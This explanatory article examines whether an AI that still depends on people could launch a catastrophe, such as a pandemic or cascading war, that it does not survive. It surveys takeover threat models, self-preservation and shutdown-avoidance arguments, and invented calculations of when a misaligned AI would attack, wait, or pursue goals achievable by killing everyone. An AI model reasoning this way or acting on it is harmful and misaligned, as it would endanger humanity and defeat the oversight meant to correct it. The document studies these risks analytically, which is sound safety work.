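# Could an AI that still depends on people cause a catastrophe it does not survive?

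## What a one-shot catastrophic action is

A one-shot action is an act whose harm continues to unfold after the system that began it has stopped running. The idea matters to the study of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) because today's AI systems depend on people to run the power stations behind the data centres, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. Some writers make the dependence argument, that an AI which needs people to keep it running has a decisive reason not to destroy them. One-shot actions are the obvious gap in this argument, because an epidemic or a war can continue after the AI that started it has stopped running.

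The attacker is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how dangerous behaviour can come from badly specified objectives or from unexpected generalization, in which a system applies what it learned to situations where doing so causes damage. The paper is conceptual and sorts possible pathways to human extinction without assigning probabilities to them.

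Persistence is an AI's continued running, with access to computers and the ability to act. An AI could persist for years on servers that people maintain. Self-sufficiency requires much more. AI systems are self-sufficient if they have enough machinery of their own to keep running and copying themselves even if every human died. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone of this kind at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone covers physical infrastructure as well as software, so a model that can run a power station does not meet it if power stations still depend on human staff. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary capabilities, though she thought a self-sufficient population was more likely than not within ten years. Before then, she expects a period when AIs and robots do much of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last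 human workers are. An AI acting in that period could misjudge whether it still needs people.

The harm from a one-shot action keeps growing, so plenty of lasting damage falls outside the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, mention a coding AI that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Switching the AI off would not have brought the data back, but the deletion was not spreading to other databases.

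Stix and colleagues place scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence, which here means how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They split that difficulty into stopping the AI from doing more and stopping the process it has already begun. They compare the process to a run of falling dominoes, which somebody might halt midway without standing the fallen ones back up. After a one-shot action, the AI may already be off, so the only difficulty is stopping the process. Their chart cannot show how common that case is, because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes.

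Official definitions of "loss of control" do not fit a one-shot catastrophic action well. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act ties the term to people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. After a one-shot action, there may be no running model to shut down or regain control of, only a disease or blackout that people cannot stop. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this case, writing that one brief action could have lasting consequences and that persistence is therefore not necessary for every serious failure.

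### The four stages

An AI's dependence on people bears very unequally on the stages of such an act.

| Stage | What happens | Must the AI be running? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The AI gains the knowledge, access and help that the act requires | Yes, perhaps for a long time |
| Launch | The AI carries out the act, or sets others to do it | Yes, until the act is under way |
| Spread without the attacker | The harm grows by its own mechanism, against whatever response people mount | No |
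| End state | The harm comes to rest at some level of severity | Only if that level requires more from the attacker |

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) similarly divides the process leading to extinction into origin, scaling and endgame, and matches these phases to the defences of prevention, response and resilience. Its origin phase includes both preparation and launch. Separating the two is useful when the attacker runs on other people's servers, because a launch may take only a moment, while preparation could take months, during which somebody could notice and shut the attacker down.

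Once the act is under way, the damage can grow in more than one way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk cascading when the damage builds through many moderate steps, as in an epidemic. They speak of leverage when a few steps multiply the damage enormously, as when a few individuals linked to a nuclear chain of command trigger a war. Cascades normally continue without any human decision. The major exception they name is escalating conflict, where people decide to go further. But the people fighting make those decisions, so the conflict could keep escalating long after the AI is gone.

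Once the attacker is gone, responders have nothing left to switch off, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it took part in. But nobody is adapting the attack to the defence either. Cascades also give responders more chances to intervene than harm that arrives at full size, and if the harm grows exponentially, an early response may achieve far more than a late one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name some properties of the harm that can make responders miss these chances, such as hindering cooperation, going unrecognized for too long, or moving too fast.

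Whether the AI has to be present at the end depends on follow-up actions, meaning anything the attacker must still do after the first act for the full harm to occur. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways in which a global catastrophe could finish the species:

- It could be everywhere that people might live.
- People could carry it with them wherever they go.
- A deliberate actor could set out to reach everybody.
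- The environment could stop supporting human life.
- Society could permanently lose an ability it needs in order to survive.

Logically, only the ending that relies on a deliberate actor requires that actor to be still running. The other endings are hard to bring about for other reasons. For example, a disease that people carry would have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples. In the three authors' examples, the AI catastrophe ends with a deliberate actor, an AI that kills people to prevent them from interfering with its objectives, while the self-spreading disease is the work of terrorists. A one-shot attack by an AI could combine the two if the AI started a disease that then spread without its help.

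### How severe the harm is

Global catastrophe means harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or more, from which civilization may still recover. Collapse is the lasting loss of the industry, trade and government that modern populations live on. Extinction is the death of every human being. Usage varies. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count an AI outcome as catastrophic only if it ends in extinction or the end of civilization, which would leave out a disaster that killed a billion people but did not end civilization.

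These levels are far apart. A disaster that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave about 80 million survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one level is not evidence for the next, and that anyone who claims a collapse is irreversible must explain why the survivors could never rebuild, not just show that they haven't done so for a long time.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a simple formula for the chance that a given risk ends in extinction:

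p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.01, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 20 and the chance of extinction is 1 in 2,000. The formula also helps to locate the disagreement over dependent AI. If the dependence argument is right, dependence lowers c, because the AI never launches the catastrophic action. If the AI does launch it and then stops running, g need not be lower, because the harm is already growing by itself. But e might be much lower if extinction requires follow-up actions.

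The AI needs people only because they supply its power, chips and repairs. It might therefore survive causing a global catastrophe, since enough industry could remain to keep its servers running. Collapse would remove that industry and stop the AI while a great many people were still alive, so its reason for restraint begins well short of extinction. If the AI had to hunt down survivors, collapse would also tend to take away the means of doing so just when it needed them. In theory there is an exception, because extinction need not pass through a separate stage of collapse, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

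### Takeovers and accidents

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales describes an AI takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. A takeover requires something that still holds the power afterwards, whereas a one-shot action only has to make people lose. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second that making the other side lose is not the same as winning, because both sides could lose.

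*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the three mechanisms of disempowerment that Bales discusses. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. An AI that has stopped running cannot dominate anyone and can hardly keep steering events, but it could have left people incapacitated before it stopped.

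The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, also argues that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Any survivors would only delay those plans. After a one-shot action, the attacker cannot act again, so it can cause only the harm that its first act set in motion.

A takeover does not require self-sufficiency either. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while depending on people for key physical tasks, though they could not then kill everyone without also destroying themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual motive for takeover, which is that misaligned AIs may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. An AI with that motive has to survive to get what it wants, so the dependence argument is most persuasive for takeovers.

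An accident needs no harmful aim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word for unintended harm from a cause people had foreseen as possible, such as a nuclear war started by a fault in a warning system. They call a risk malicious when somebody intended the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger list human error, bugs in the AI and non-aligned AI as separate causes. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment from what they call pure malfunction, and they expect that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if somebody solved alignment.

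An accident and an attack can look identical once they are under way, since a virus spreads the same way whether someone released it deliberately or by mistake. But the harm an AI would do to itself can deter it only if it foresees that harm, so the dependence argument gives no protection against accidents. A misaligned AI that does great damage as a side effect of an unrelated aim falls between the two. Dependence would restrain it only if it foresaw the harm to itself and valued its own future enough to avoid it.

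### The routes and the positions

A contagious disease passes from person to person with no further help from whoever released it. In a cascading failure, each failed part overloads or disables others, and the failure could spread this way through power grids and computer networks. A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two states, whose own decisions would then keep it going.

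Researchers have worked out a few of these routes in some detail. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 were engineered pandemics, two were disruptions of critical infrastructure and one was a large-scale war. These counts reflect what people have written about and don't measure how likely any of the scenarios are.

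There are three positions on whether an AI that still needs people could cause such a catastrophe. AI Impacts holds that dependence protects people, because an AI with long-term goals would doom those goals by killing everyone who keeps it running. The opposing view is that dependence does not protect people, because an attack can succeed even if the attacker does not survive. AI Impacts concedes this possibility, which it calls murder-suicide. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that a single attack would not cause full extinction, which would require further actions by an AI able to operate without people.

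## The case that dependence on people protects them

The writer Samuel Butler made the dependence argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an article published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863. He predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people for their existence as much as people depend on animals (reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*). This dependence would last until the machines had developed "reproductive organs" of their own (quoted by the literary website The Marginalian, 2022). On this argument, people are safe until the machines become self-sufficient.

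Butler's comparison is not very reassuring. Farmers depend on cattle but still slaughter them, although Butler pointed out that machines could not eat people. People once depended on horses, and the number of horses fell sharply when cars did the same work better.

There was still little writing on this argument in 2012, when researchers drafting a survey of responses to AI risk gave it a category, "They Will Need Us". They had two sources for it, including Butler. The category covered the claim that people supply something an AI cannot replace. The researchers kept this separate from the economic claim that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, since an AI could lose a profitable trading partner and carry on.

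### The argument in steps

AI Impacts applied the argument to modern systems in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically.) With the unstated premises filled in, it goes like this:

1. The AI has goals that reach far into the future, and it can pursue them better if it keeps running.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, working chips and repairs.
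3. At present only people can supply these, and a great many people have to take part.
4. If those people died or their industries collapsed, the supply would stop before the AI could replace it.
5. The AI knows all this.
6. The AI has a better chance of achieving its goals by leaving people alone for now than by attacking them.

It follows that a misaligned AI will not deliberately cause collapse or extinction until it can do without people. The argument doesn't rule out a smaller catastrophe.

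AI Impacts calls murdering all humans suicide for the AI. The argument also works under the weaker assumption that attacking is a worse bet for the AI than holding back. Suppose an AI puts its chance of surviving an attack at 30%, and would get as much of what it wants with people as without them. It should hold back if it thinks its chance of surviving alongside people is better than 30%. But waiting is also risky, because people might shut it down or build a rival AI that takes over its computers. If the AI puts its chance of surviving alongside people at only 20%, it should attack, even though the attack will probably destroy it.

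The argument is strongest when the AI can wait safely. For example, it might earn money online and quietly rent servers in several places, which would give it a stake in the economy that keeps those servers running. The argument would be weaker if developers made an AI expect certain deletion, because that AI would have little to lose.

### What people supply

People run the power plants that supply the grid, and other people have to make and fit replacements for the many parts that can break. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, at about five to seven years. Making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step.

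Much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips is tacit, meaning that engineers carry it in their heads. They pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. AI Impacts concludes that good robots would not be enough for an AI to replace these engineers. Most people have capable hands but can't make advanced chips without learning the particular skills.

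In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how much of this knowledge an AI could pick up. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. If so, an AI whose robots were clumsier than human workers might take even longer.

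Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the self-sufficiency milestone, replied that companies can make money by automating what a Taiwanese chip engineer does, so they will train AI systems on those skills. She added that AI systems may become good enough at learning to work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that chip factories would gain much from replacing their remaining workers, because he thought they had probably automated most routine tasks already. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply.

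Trial and error takes time, however, which the AI might not have after an attack. AI Impacts argues that an AI could be confident of replacing its whole supply chain only if it tested every part beforehand, and that people could detect such tests much more easily than a lie about its goals. Testing chip production, for example, would require a factory, which an AI can't hide the way it can hide its goals inside a computation.

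This is a good reply to the idea that an AI would secretly prepare to live without people, but it is weaker if people run the tests themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that AI companies, chip manufacturers and equipment makers would race to automate their own work as soon as AI systems could do it. She doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Each firm would then test whether AI could run its part of the supply chain, for ordinary commercial reasons. AI Impacts notes that asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself would be obviously dangerous. But enough requests that look safe, such as running a mine or repairing a transformer, could amount to the same test.

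An AI might instead persuade or enslave the people whose skills it needs. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be hard, because the AI would have to win over all the relevant people across the world, not just a small hand-picked group. How hard it would be depends on how many people the AI needs.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Even 80 million would be only 1% of everyone alive, so in principle an AI could depend on people and still not need the other 99%. But those workers rely on other people for food, medicine and transport, so the AI would indirectly need those people too. Neither Cotra nor Lee worked out how many people this wider group includes.

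They disagreed more sharply about how small the number could become. Cotra described an AI economy with millions of robots, in which perhaps only thousands of people would still do the odd jobs that the robots could not. These people would need no special expertise, and could wear cameras and earpieces while the AI told them what to do.

Lee agreed that an AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thought it would need far more of them. A robot might do 99% of a job and still need somebody nearby for the remaining 1%. If the AI economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Similar jobs exist along telephone lines, in forests and in the crawl spaces under buildings, so the AI couldn't gather all its workers in one place. Lee first suggested it would need tens of millions of workers, then said he didn't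 know whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Who is protected depends on how many people the AI needs. While it needs tens of millions of people in many industries and countries, it can hardly use an indiscriminate weapon such as a contagious disease without losing workers it can't spare. If it needs only a few thousand, it might be able to keep them safe while everyone else dies. Cotra similarly argues about takeovers that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

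Cotra wants someone to map the entire AI production chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Premise 3 depends on that number, and until someone does the count, we only have a guess.

### When AI might stop needing people

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years. In her debate with Lee, she repeated her view that one would more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

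Part of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra believes humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their software isn't good enough, and software is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. A human body can work for decades in many conditions, while a robot that wears out an elbow motor every week would cost too much to repair.

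Lee's scepticism comes from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, whose small robots delivered lunches around a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why. Self-driving cars handled most situations well for years before they were reliable enough to work without a driver. Lee expects that after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, manufacturers will need another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

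Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if robots were already good enough and production was doubling every year. At that rate, factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year would have made about ten million after ten years, enough to supply the millions she thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but not that today's robots are the start of such a trend, because nobody can predict when they will be reliable enough.

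Cotra also thinks AI systems might not need humanoid robots, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out, but he thought it might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. This route would especially weaken the dependence argument, since the AI could skip much of the industrial growth that might warn people.

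Both sets of numbers are informed judgements rather than results from a model of the supply chain. Even on Cotra's timeline, AIs would probably depend on people for several more years. But the forecasts are for full self-sufficiency, and an AI could attack people and survive before then if the existing infrastructure could keep it running until it had built something better.

### How long the infrastructure would last

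Critics of the dependence argument object to premise 4 because machines can keep working after their operators die. A hydroelectric or nuclear plant might run for weeks or months without staff, they say, and solar panels could last far longer. Homes and factories would no longer need electricity once people were gone, so an AI could direct what was left to its own computers. It could also prepare by storing fuel or moving to a data centre with its own power station.

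The critics also dispute how soon the AI would need new chips, claiming that chips can last several decades, particularly when unused. This need not contradict the AI Impacts figure of five to seven years, which is for GPUs in service. If the AI inherited a large stock of chips, ran a tenth of them at a time and replaced each batch after six years, the stock would last 60 years, provided the chips in storage did not decay. Millions of new chips would be sitting in warehouses, and the AI might also learn to do more with each one.

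On this view, the AI needs only one place with power, computers and some robots when it attacks, because it can slowly rebuild the rest of a robot economy from there. Advocates add that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would probably be improving its software very quickly by then, so it might be only weeks or months from being able to build whatever it lacked.

Defenders of the dependence argument reasonably point out that somebody has to swap the chips, clean the cooling systems and repair the equipment that connects solar panels to computers. A few robots could do some of this, but rebuilding the industry that makes chips is a much larger job, because each factory relies on suppliers of materials like ultra-pure water and silicon. One defender imagined being uploaded into a computer of his choice, with control of any 10,000 robots. He guessed that he would still find it hard to survive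 more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

The disagreement is about whether the AI could keep enough of the equipment people left behind working until it had built replacements. An AI that could keep running for ten years and rebuild in five would survive killing everyone, but one that could run for only six months almost certainly would not.

Nobody in this debate has estimated, for the same AI, both how long it could run without people and how long rebuilding would take. AI Impacts gives the lifetime of a GPU but not of an unattended grid. The critics give rough figures for individual power sources but almost nothing on how many robots rebuilding would require. One person who had said the power would fail soon after people died first put this at days or weeks, then agreed that months seemed plausible. A commenter on the AI Impacts post said that an AI would obviously need people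 for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. He complained that the post overstated the difficulties by ignoring partial solutions that an AI would look for.

The critics have shown that an AI that depends on people today would not necessarily stop working if they died. They have not shown that an AI with today's robots could rebuild in time, and for now the shortage of capable robots is the best reason to think it could not. Their objection will become stronger as companies build more robots and automate more factories, even if AI is still far from self-sufficient.

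### Would dependence make AI systems helpful?

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's idea with a mathematical model of natural selection. The AIs in the model do not reason about their own survival. They belong to lineages, which are families of copies that share the same weights (the learned numbers inside an AI) and infrastructure. A lineage becomes more common if its behaviour produces more copies.

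In every training and deployment cycle, each copy of the AI either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits all the copies at once, and people then restore some of them. If people favour the copies that have helped them, helping people works like insurance against these shocks.

Let *p* be the chance of a shock in a given cycle, *c* the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up, and *f* the share of copies that help. Each selfish copy leaves *m* copies in a normal cycle, and each copy that people restore leaves *h*<sub>H</sub> after a shock. Suppose that people restore only helpful copies and that the lineage cannot restore itself. Its average logarithmic growth per cycle is then

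*p* log(*f h*<sub>H</sub>) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *cf*))

Increasing the share of copies that help people, *f*, improves the first term and worsens the second. The best share is *f* = *p*/*c*, or 1 if *p*/*c* is greater than 1. If the chance of a shock (*p*) is 2% and the cost of helping (*c*) is 10%, the best share is one copy in five. A lineage in which no copies help people would grow faster in normal times but disappear at the first shock.

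Lo and Zhao then let people make mistakes and let the AIs repair themselves. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Every copy also leaves *h*<sub>A</sub> copies after a shock through the lineage's own efforts. If people give no other rewards, the best share becomes

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1)

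with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first subtraction is for help that reaches selfish copies by mistake, and the other is for self-repair. With the same 2% and 10%, and no self-repair, the helpful share falls from 20% to about 8% if people are right nine times out of ten. It falls to zero if they are right less than about 86% of the time.

Even if people never make a mistake, selection stops favouring helpfulness once the AIs' capacity to repair themselves reaches about 0.20 of human capacity. People would still provide about five-sixths of a helpful copy's recovery at that point. So an AI can depend heavily on people in general and gain nothing from being good to them. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

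Dependence can also weaken. In the model, a lineage can put resources into repairing itself, and it switches abruptly from helping people to self-repair once self-repair protects it better. A growing AI population can spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. People may stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

Lo and Zhao find some protection when AIs cannot restore themselves at all. If selfish AIs harm people, the human population shrinks and has less capacity to restore AIs. Shocks then reduce the AI population, which reduces the harm and allows people to recover. The human population therefore cannot decline permanently towards zero, though it could still fall very low. If human help stopped completely, the next shock would eliminate the AIs. Lo and Zhao assume between 25 and 120 AI cycles in each human generation. With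 a 2% chance of a shock per cycle, the AIs would have at least a 40% chance of disappearing within one generation if it contained 25 cycles, and at least a 91% chance if it contained 120.

This protection works only if the harm declines along with the AIs that cause it. A single action could cause harm that continues without them, such as a disease that keeps spreading after the last AI has stopped running. Natural selection also needs many cycles to remove a self-destructive lineage, which may cause a catastrophe within a single cycle.

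### Would a calculating AI hold back?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that reasons about its future, cares nothing for people, and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft for less than the theft costs them, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but is patient enough, and people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they stay.

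His next case is closest to the dependence argument. People face a single AI that they can neither punish nor escape. If it seizes everything, it gains *S* immediately and only *s* in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. If it takes a moderate amount, it gains *T* every period. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a gain one period from now, relative to the same gain today. It prefers moderation when

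*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI holds back if *δ* is at least 0.67. If seizing everything also killed everyone, *s* would be zero and the threshold would fall to 0.6, so the AI would hold back even if it were slightly less patient.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people or other systems can back it up. But *δ* also depends on the chance that the AI will still be running in the next period. If the AI expects a 50% chance of permanent shutdown each period, *δ* cannot be higher than 0.5, however patient the AI is otherwise. With the numbers above, the AI would then seize everything. So the argument is less reliable for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon.

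In the last case, the AI can take from people only once. People can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and it will if it doesn't mind a short delay. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

These results are about trade more than survival. Thompson's AI profits from human output but would not die without it, so an AI that needed people to keep it running would have even more reason to hold back. But once his AI is too strong to punish, people are only a source of income and never a threat. A weaker AI that fears shutdown would have an additional reason to attack, which his calculation leaves out. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but could still harm people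 as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people might then pay it to stop.

### What the AI must want and believe

The dependence argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. AI Impacts admits that this isn't obvious, but argues that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to kill everyone. Many long-term goals are easier to achieve with more resources and power, which is the usual explanation of why an AI might turn on people. So an AI that is dangerous because of its long-term goals should also be careful about its own survival.

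Thompson is more worried about short-sighted AIs. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term preferences so that they don't seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that doesn't care about next year has no reason to leave people the means to produce anything. The two views are compatible, since a short-sighted AI may be less likely to gather power but do more damage if it already has power.

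However, the reply from AI Impacts does not cover an AI with a long-term goal that an attack could achieve by itself. Such an AI could care about the distant future without needing to be there, so premise 1 is false for it.

The AI also has to be right about what it needs. Overestimating its dependence on people would only make it hold back unnecessarily, which hurts nobody. But if it underestimates its dependence, it may attack, kill people, and then fail when the power grid does. Tacit knowledge makes this mistake more likely. An AI that has learned chip-making from documents cannot easily tell what the engineers never wrote down, and it might discover the gap only when a machine breaks and nobody is left to ask.

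With a one-shot action, the AI must also predict how far the harm will spread. It might choose a disaster that it expects the power companies and chip factories to survive, then be unable to stop the harm from spreading to them.

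## The case that an AI need not survive its own attack

An AI that couldn't last a week without people might still be able to kill a great many of them, because its dependence limits what it can gain from a catastrophe without limiting how much it can destroy.

Critics who argue this way accept that dependence on people gives many AIs a reason for restraint, but they deny that it gives every AI one. The disagreement is mainly about why an AI would do something that ends its own existence.

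People sometimes carry out attacks they don't expect to survive. AI Impacts mentions murder-suicide among humans as a problem worth considering, though a smaller one than killing for power. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a long history of individuals and groups who tried to bring about the apocalypse. Some intended to die in it, while others expected to be among the few who were saved. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, was of the second kind. Its leaders at first only predicted the apocalypse, then tried to cause it, and by Nielsen's account their attacks killed dozens of people. Most such groups were not very competent. These cases show that an intelligent being can want a catastrophe it won't survive, but they are weak evidence of how often an AI would.

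### Why most goals favour survival

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. A doctor and a politician want different things, but both can use money. Steve Omohundro applied this idea to AI in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) recounts that he expected goal-directed systems to become more efficient, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even without a survival instinct, a chess computer whose only goal is winning has a reason to stay on, because it can't win if somebody switches it off mid-game.

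The philosopher Nick Bostrom later combined this with the claim that a very intelligent AI could have almost any final goal. On his view, even if we don't know an AI's final goal, we can guess that it will try to keep running and gather resources. That gives it a reason to attack people, who might switch it off, but also a reason to avoid destroying itself in the attack.

AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to attack anyone. This reply is only as strong as the link between having long-term goals and having a reason to attack. Sienicki and Sienicki write that whether continued operation becomes useful to an AI depends on the system and on the constraints it works under.

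Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to check how general the pattern is. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, chose at random how much she desires each way the world could turn out, and asked which choices would be rational for her. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. He concluded that we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival. But he found that she leans towards options that leave less to chance, keep her desires unchanged and give her more choices later.

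In a later comment, Gallow explained that Sia can have desires about worlds where she dies early or never existed, so her goal "can be achieved even if she's not around". This helps to explain his result, but it is also why the result may not apply to real AI systems. Companies train AI systems to complete tasks rather than choosing their goals at random, and most tasks need somebody to keep working on them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also tests convergence by asking what an agent with randomly generated goals would probably do, so its answer depends on what "randomly generated" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) agrees with Gallow that showing AIs will seek power in a harmful way requires further assumptions about what they want.

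Gallow's result weakens an argument on each side of the debate about dependent AI. If fewer AIs have a reason to preserve themselves, fewer would kill people to avoid shutdown, but fewer would also spare people to keep the power on.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar instead tried to derive shutdown-avoidance from how an AI is trained. Training rewards an AI for what it does in familiar situations but doesn't determine which rewards it learns for new ones. Suppose that in a new situation the AI can either shut down or go to a state that it can keep returning to. For every set of learned rewards that favours shutdown, there is another with the rewards for those two outcomes swapped, which favours staying on if the AI gives enough weight to future rewards. If there are nine states it could keep returning to, each set that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If training is equally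 likely to produce any of these sets, the chance that the AI shuts down is at most one in ten.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this proviso implausible because, by the same logic, an AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it. In practice, today's models learn what stealing is and apply it to new cases fairly reliably. He also objects that an AI may have several final goals. Staying switched on could help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, and an existential catastrophe would badly set back many final goals. An AI could therefore have reasons to spare people that are unrelated to its own survival.

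### When to act and when to wait

Imagine an AI considering an attack that it would certainly not survive. Let *a* be the chance that the attack achieves its goal and *w* the chance that the goal comes about if it holds back. An AI that cares only about this goal attacks if

*a* > *w*

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance (*a*) of achieving the AI's goal, and waiting has a 2% chance (*w*). If the goal can be achieved without the AI, it attacks, even though the attack has a 95% chance of failing. It waits if it must still be running for the goal to be achieved, because it would not survive the attack.

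In most cases the AI would not be certain of dying. Let *s* be the chance that it survives a successful attack, and suppose that it achieves its goal if it survives. An AI that must be running to achieve its goal attacks if *a* × *s* is greater than *w*. With the same numbers, it attacks if *s* is above 40%. An AI whose goal does not depend on its survival can ignore *s*.

An AI that waits may still be able to attack later. If it expects a 70% chance of still running next year, and a 10% chance that an attack then would succeed, waiting gives it a 7% chance of success. Even an AI that cares nothing for its own survival should then wait if an attack now is less likely than that to succeed, which gives people another year to notice the problem. If the AI thinks it has only a 30% chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it a 3% chance of success, and it attacks immediately if its chance now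 is higher.

Caring somewhat about people, as a second goal, can also change the AI's decision. Suppose the attack kills everyone if it succeeds and nobody if it fails. Attacking adds three percentage points to the chance of reaching the main goal and five to the chance of human extinction. The AI holds back if it values human survival more than 60% as much as its main goal. If the attack were certain to kill everyone even if it failed, the AI would need to value human survival only just over 3% as much to hold back.

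These numbers are invented, and an AI need not decide this way. But the calculation helps identify which motives could defeat the dependence argument.

### Goals that an AI could achieve by dying

One critic of the dependence argument imagined an AI with a badly specified objective, such as minimizing future human-caused global warming. Killing everyone would achieve this even if the AI then stopped running, because nobody would be left to burn fossil fuels. By contrast, an AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible would need to keep running, because production would stop when it did.

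The AI Impacts reply fails in the warming case because the AI's goal covers centuries of future emissions but gives it no reason to survive.

An attack that the AI does not survive can achieve its goal only if the result lasts without anyone maintaining it, and this limits the goals that such an attack could serve. An AI that wanted to end coal burning, for example, would fail if survivors rebuilt their industry and began burning coal again, so its attack would have to kill everyone or cause a permanent collapse. Such an attack best suits a goal of preventing something that only people do. Goals of producing as much as possible of something, or of protecting something from decay, usually require the AI or a successor to keep working.

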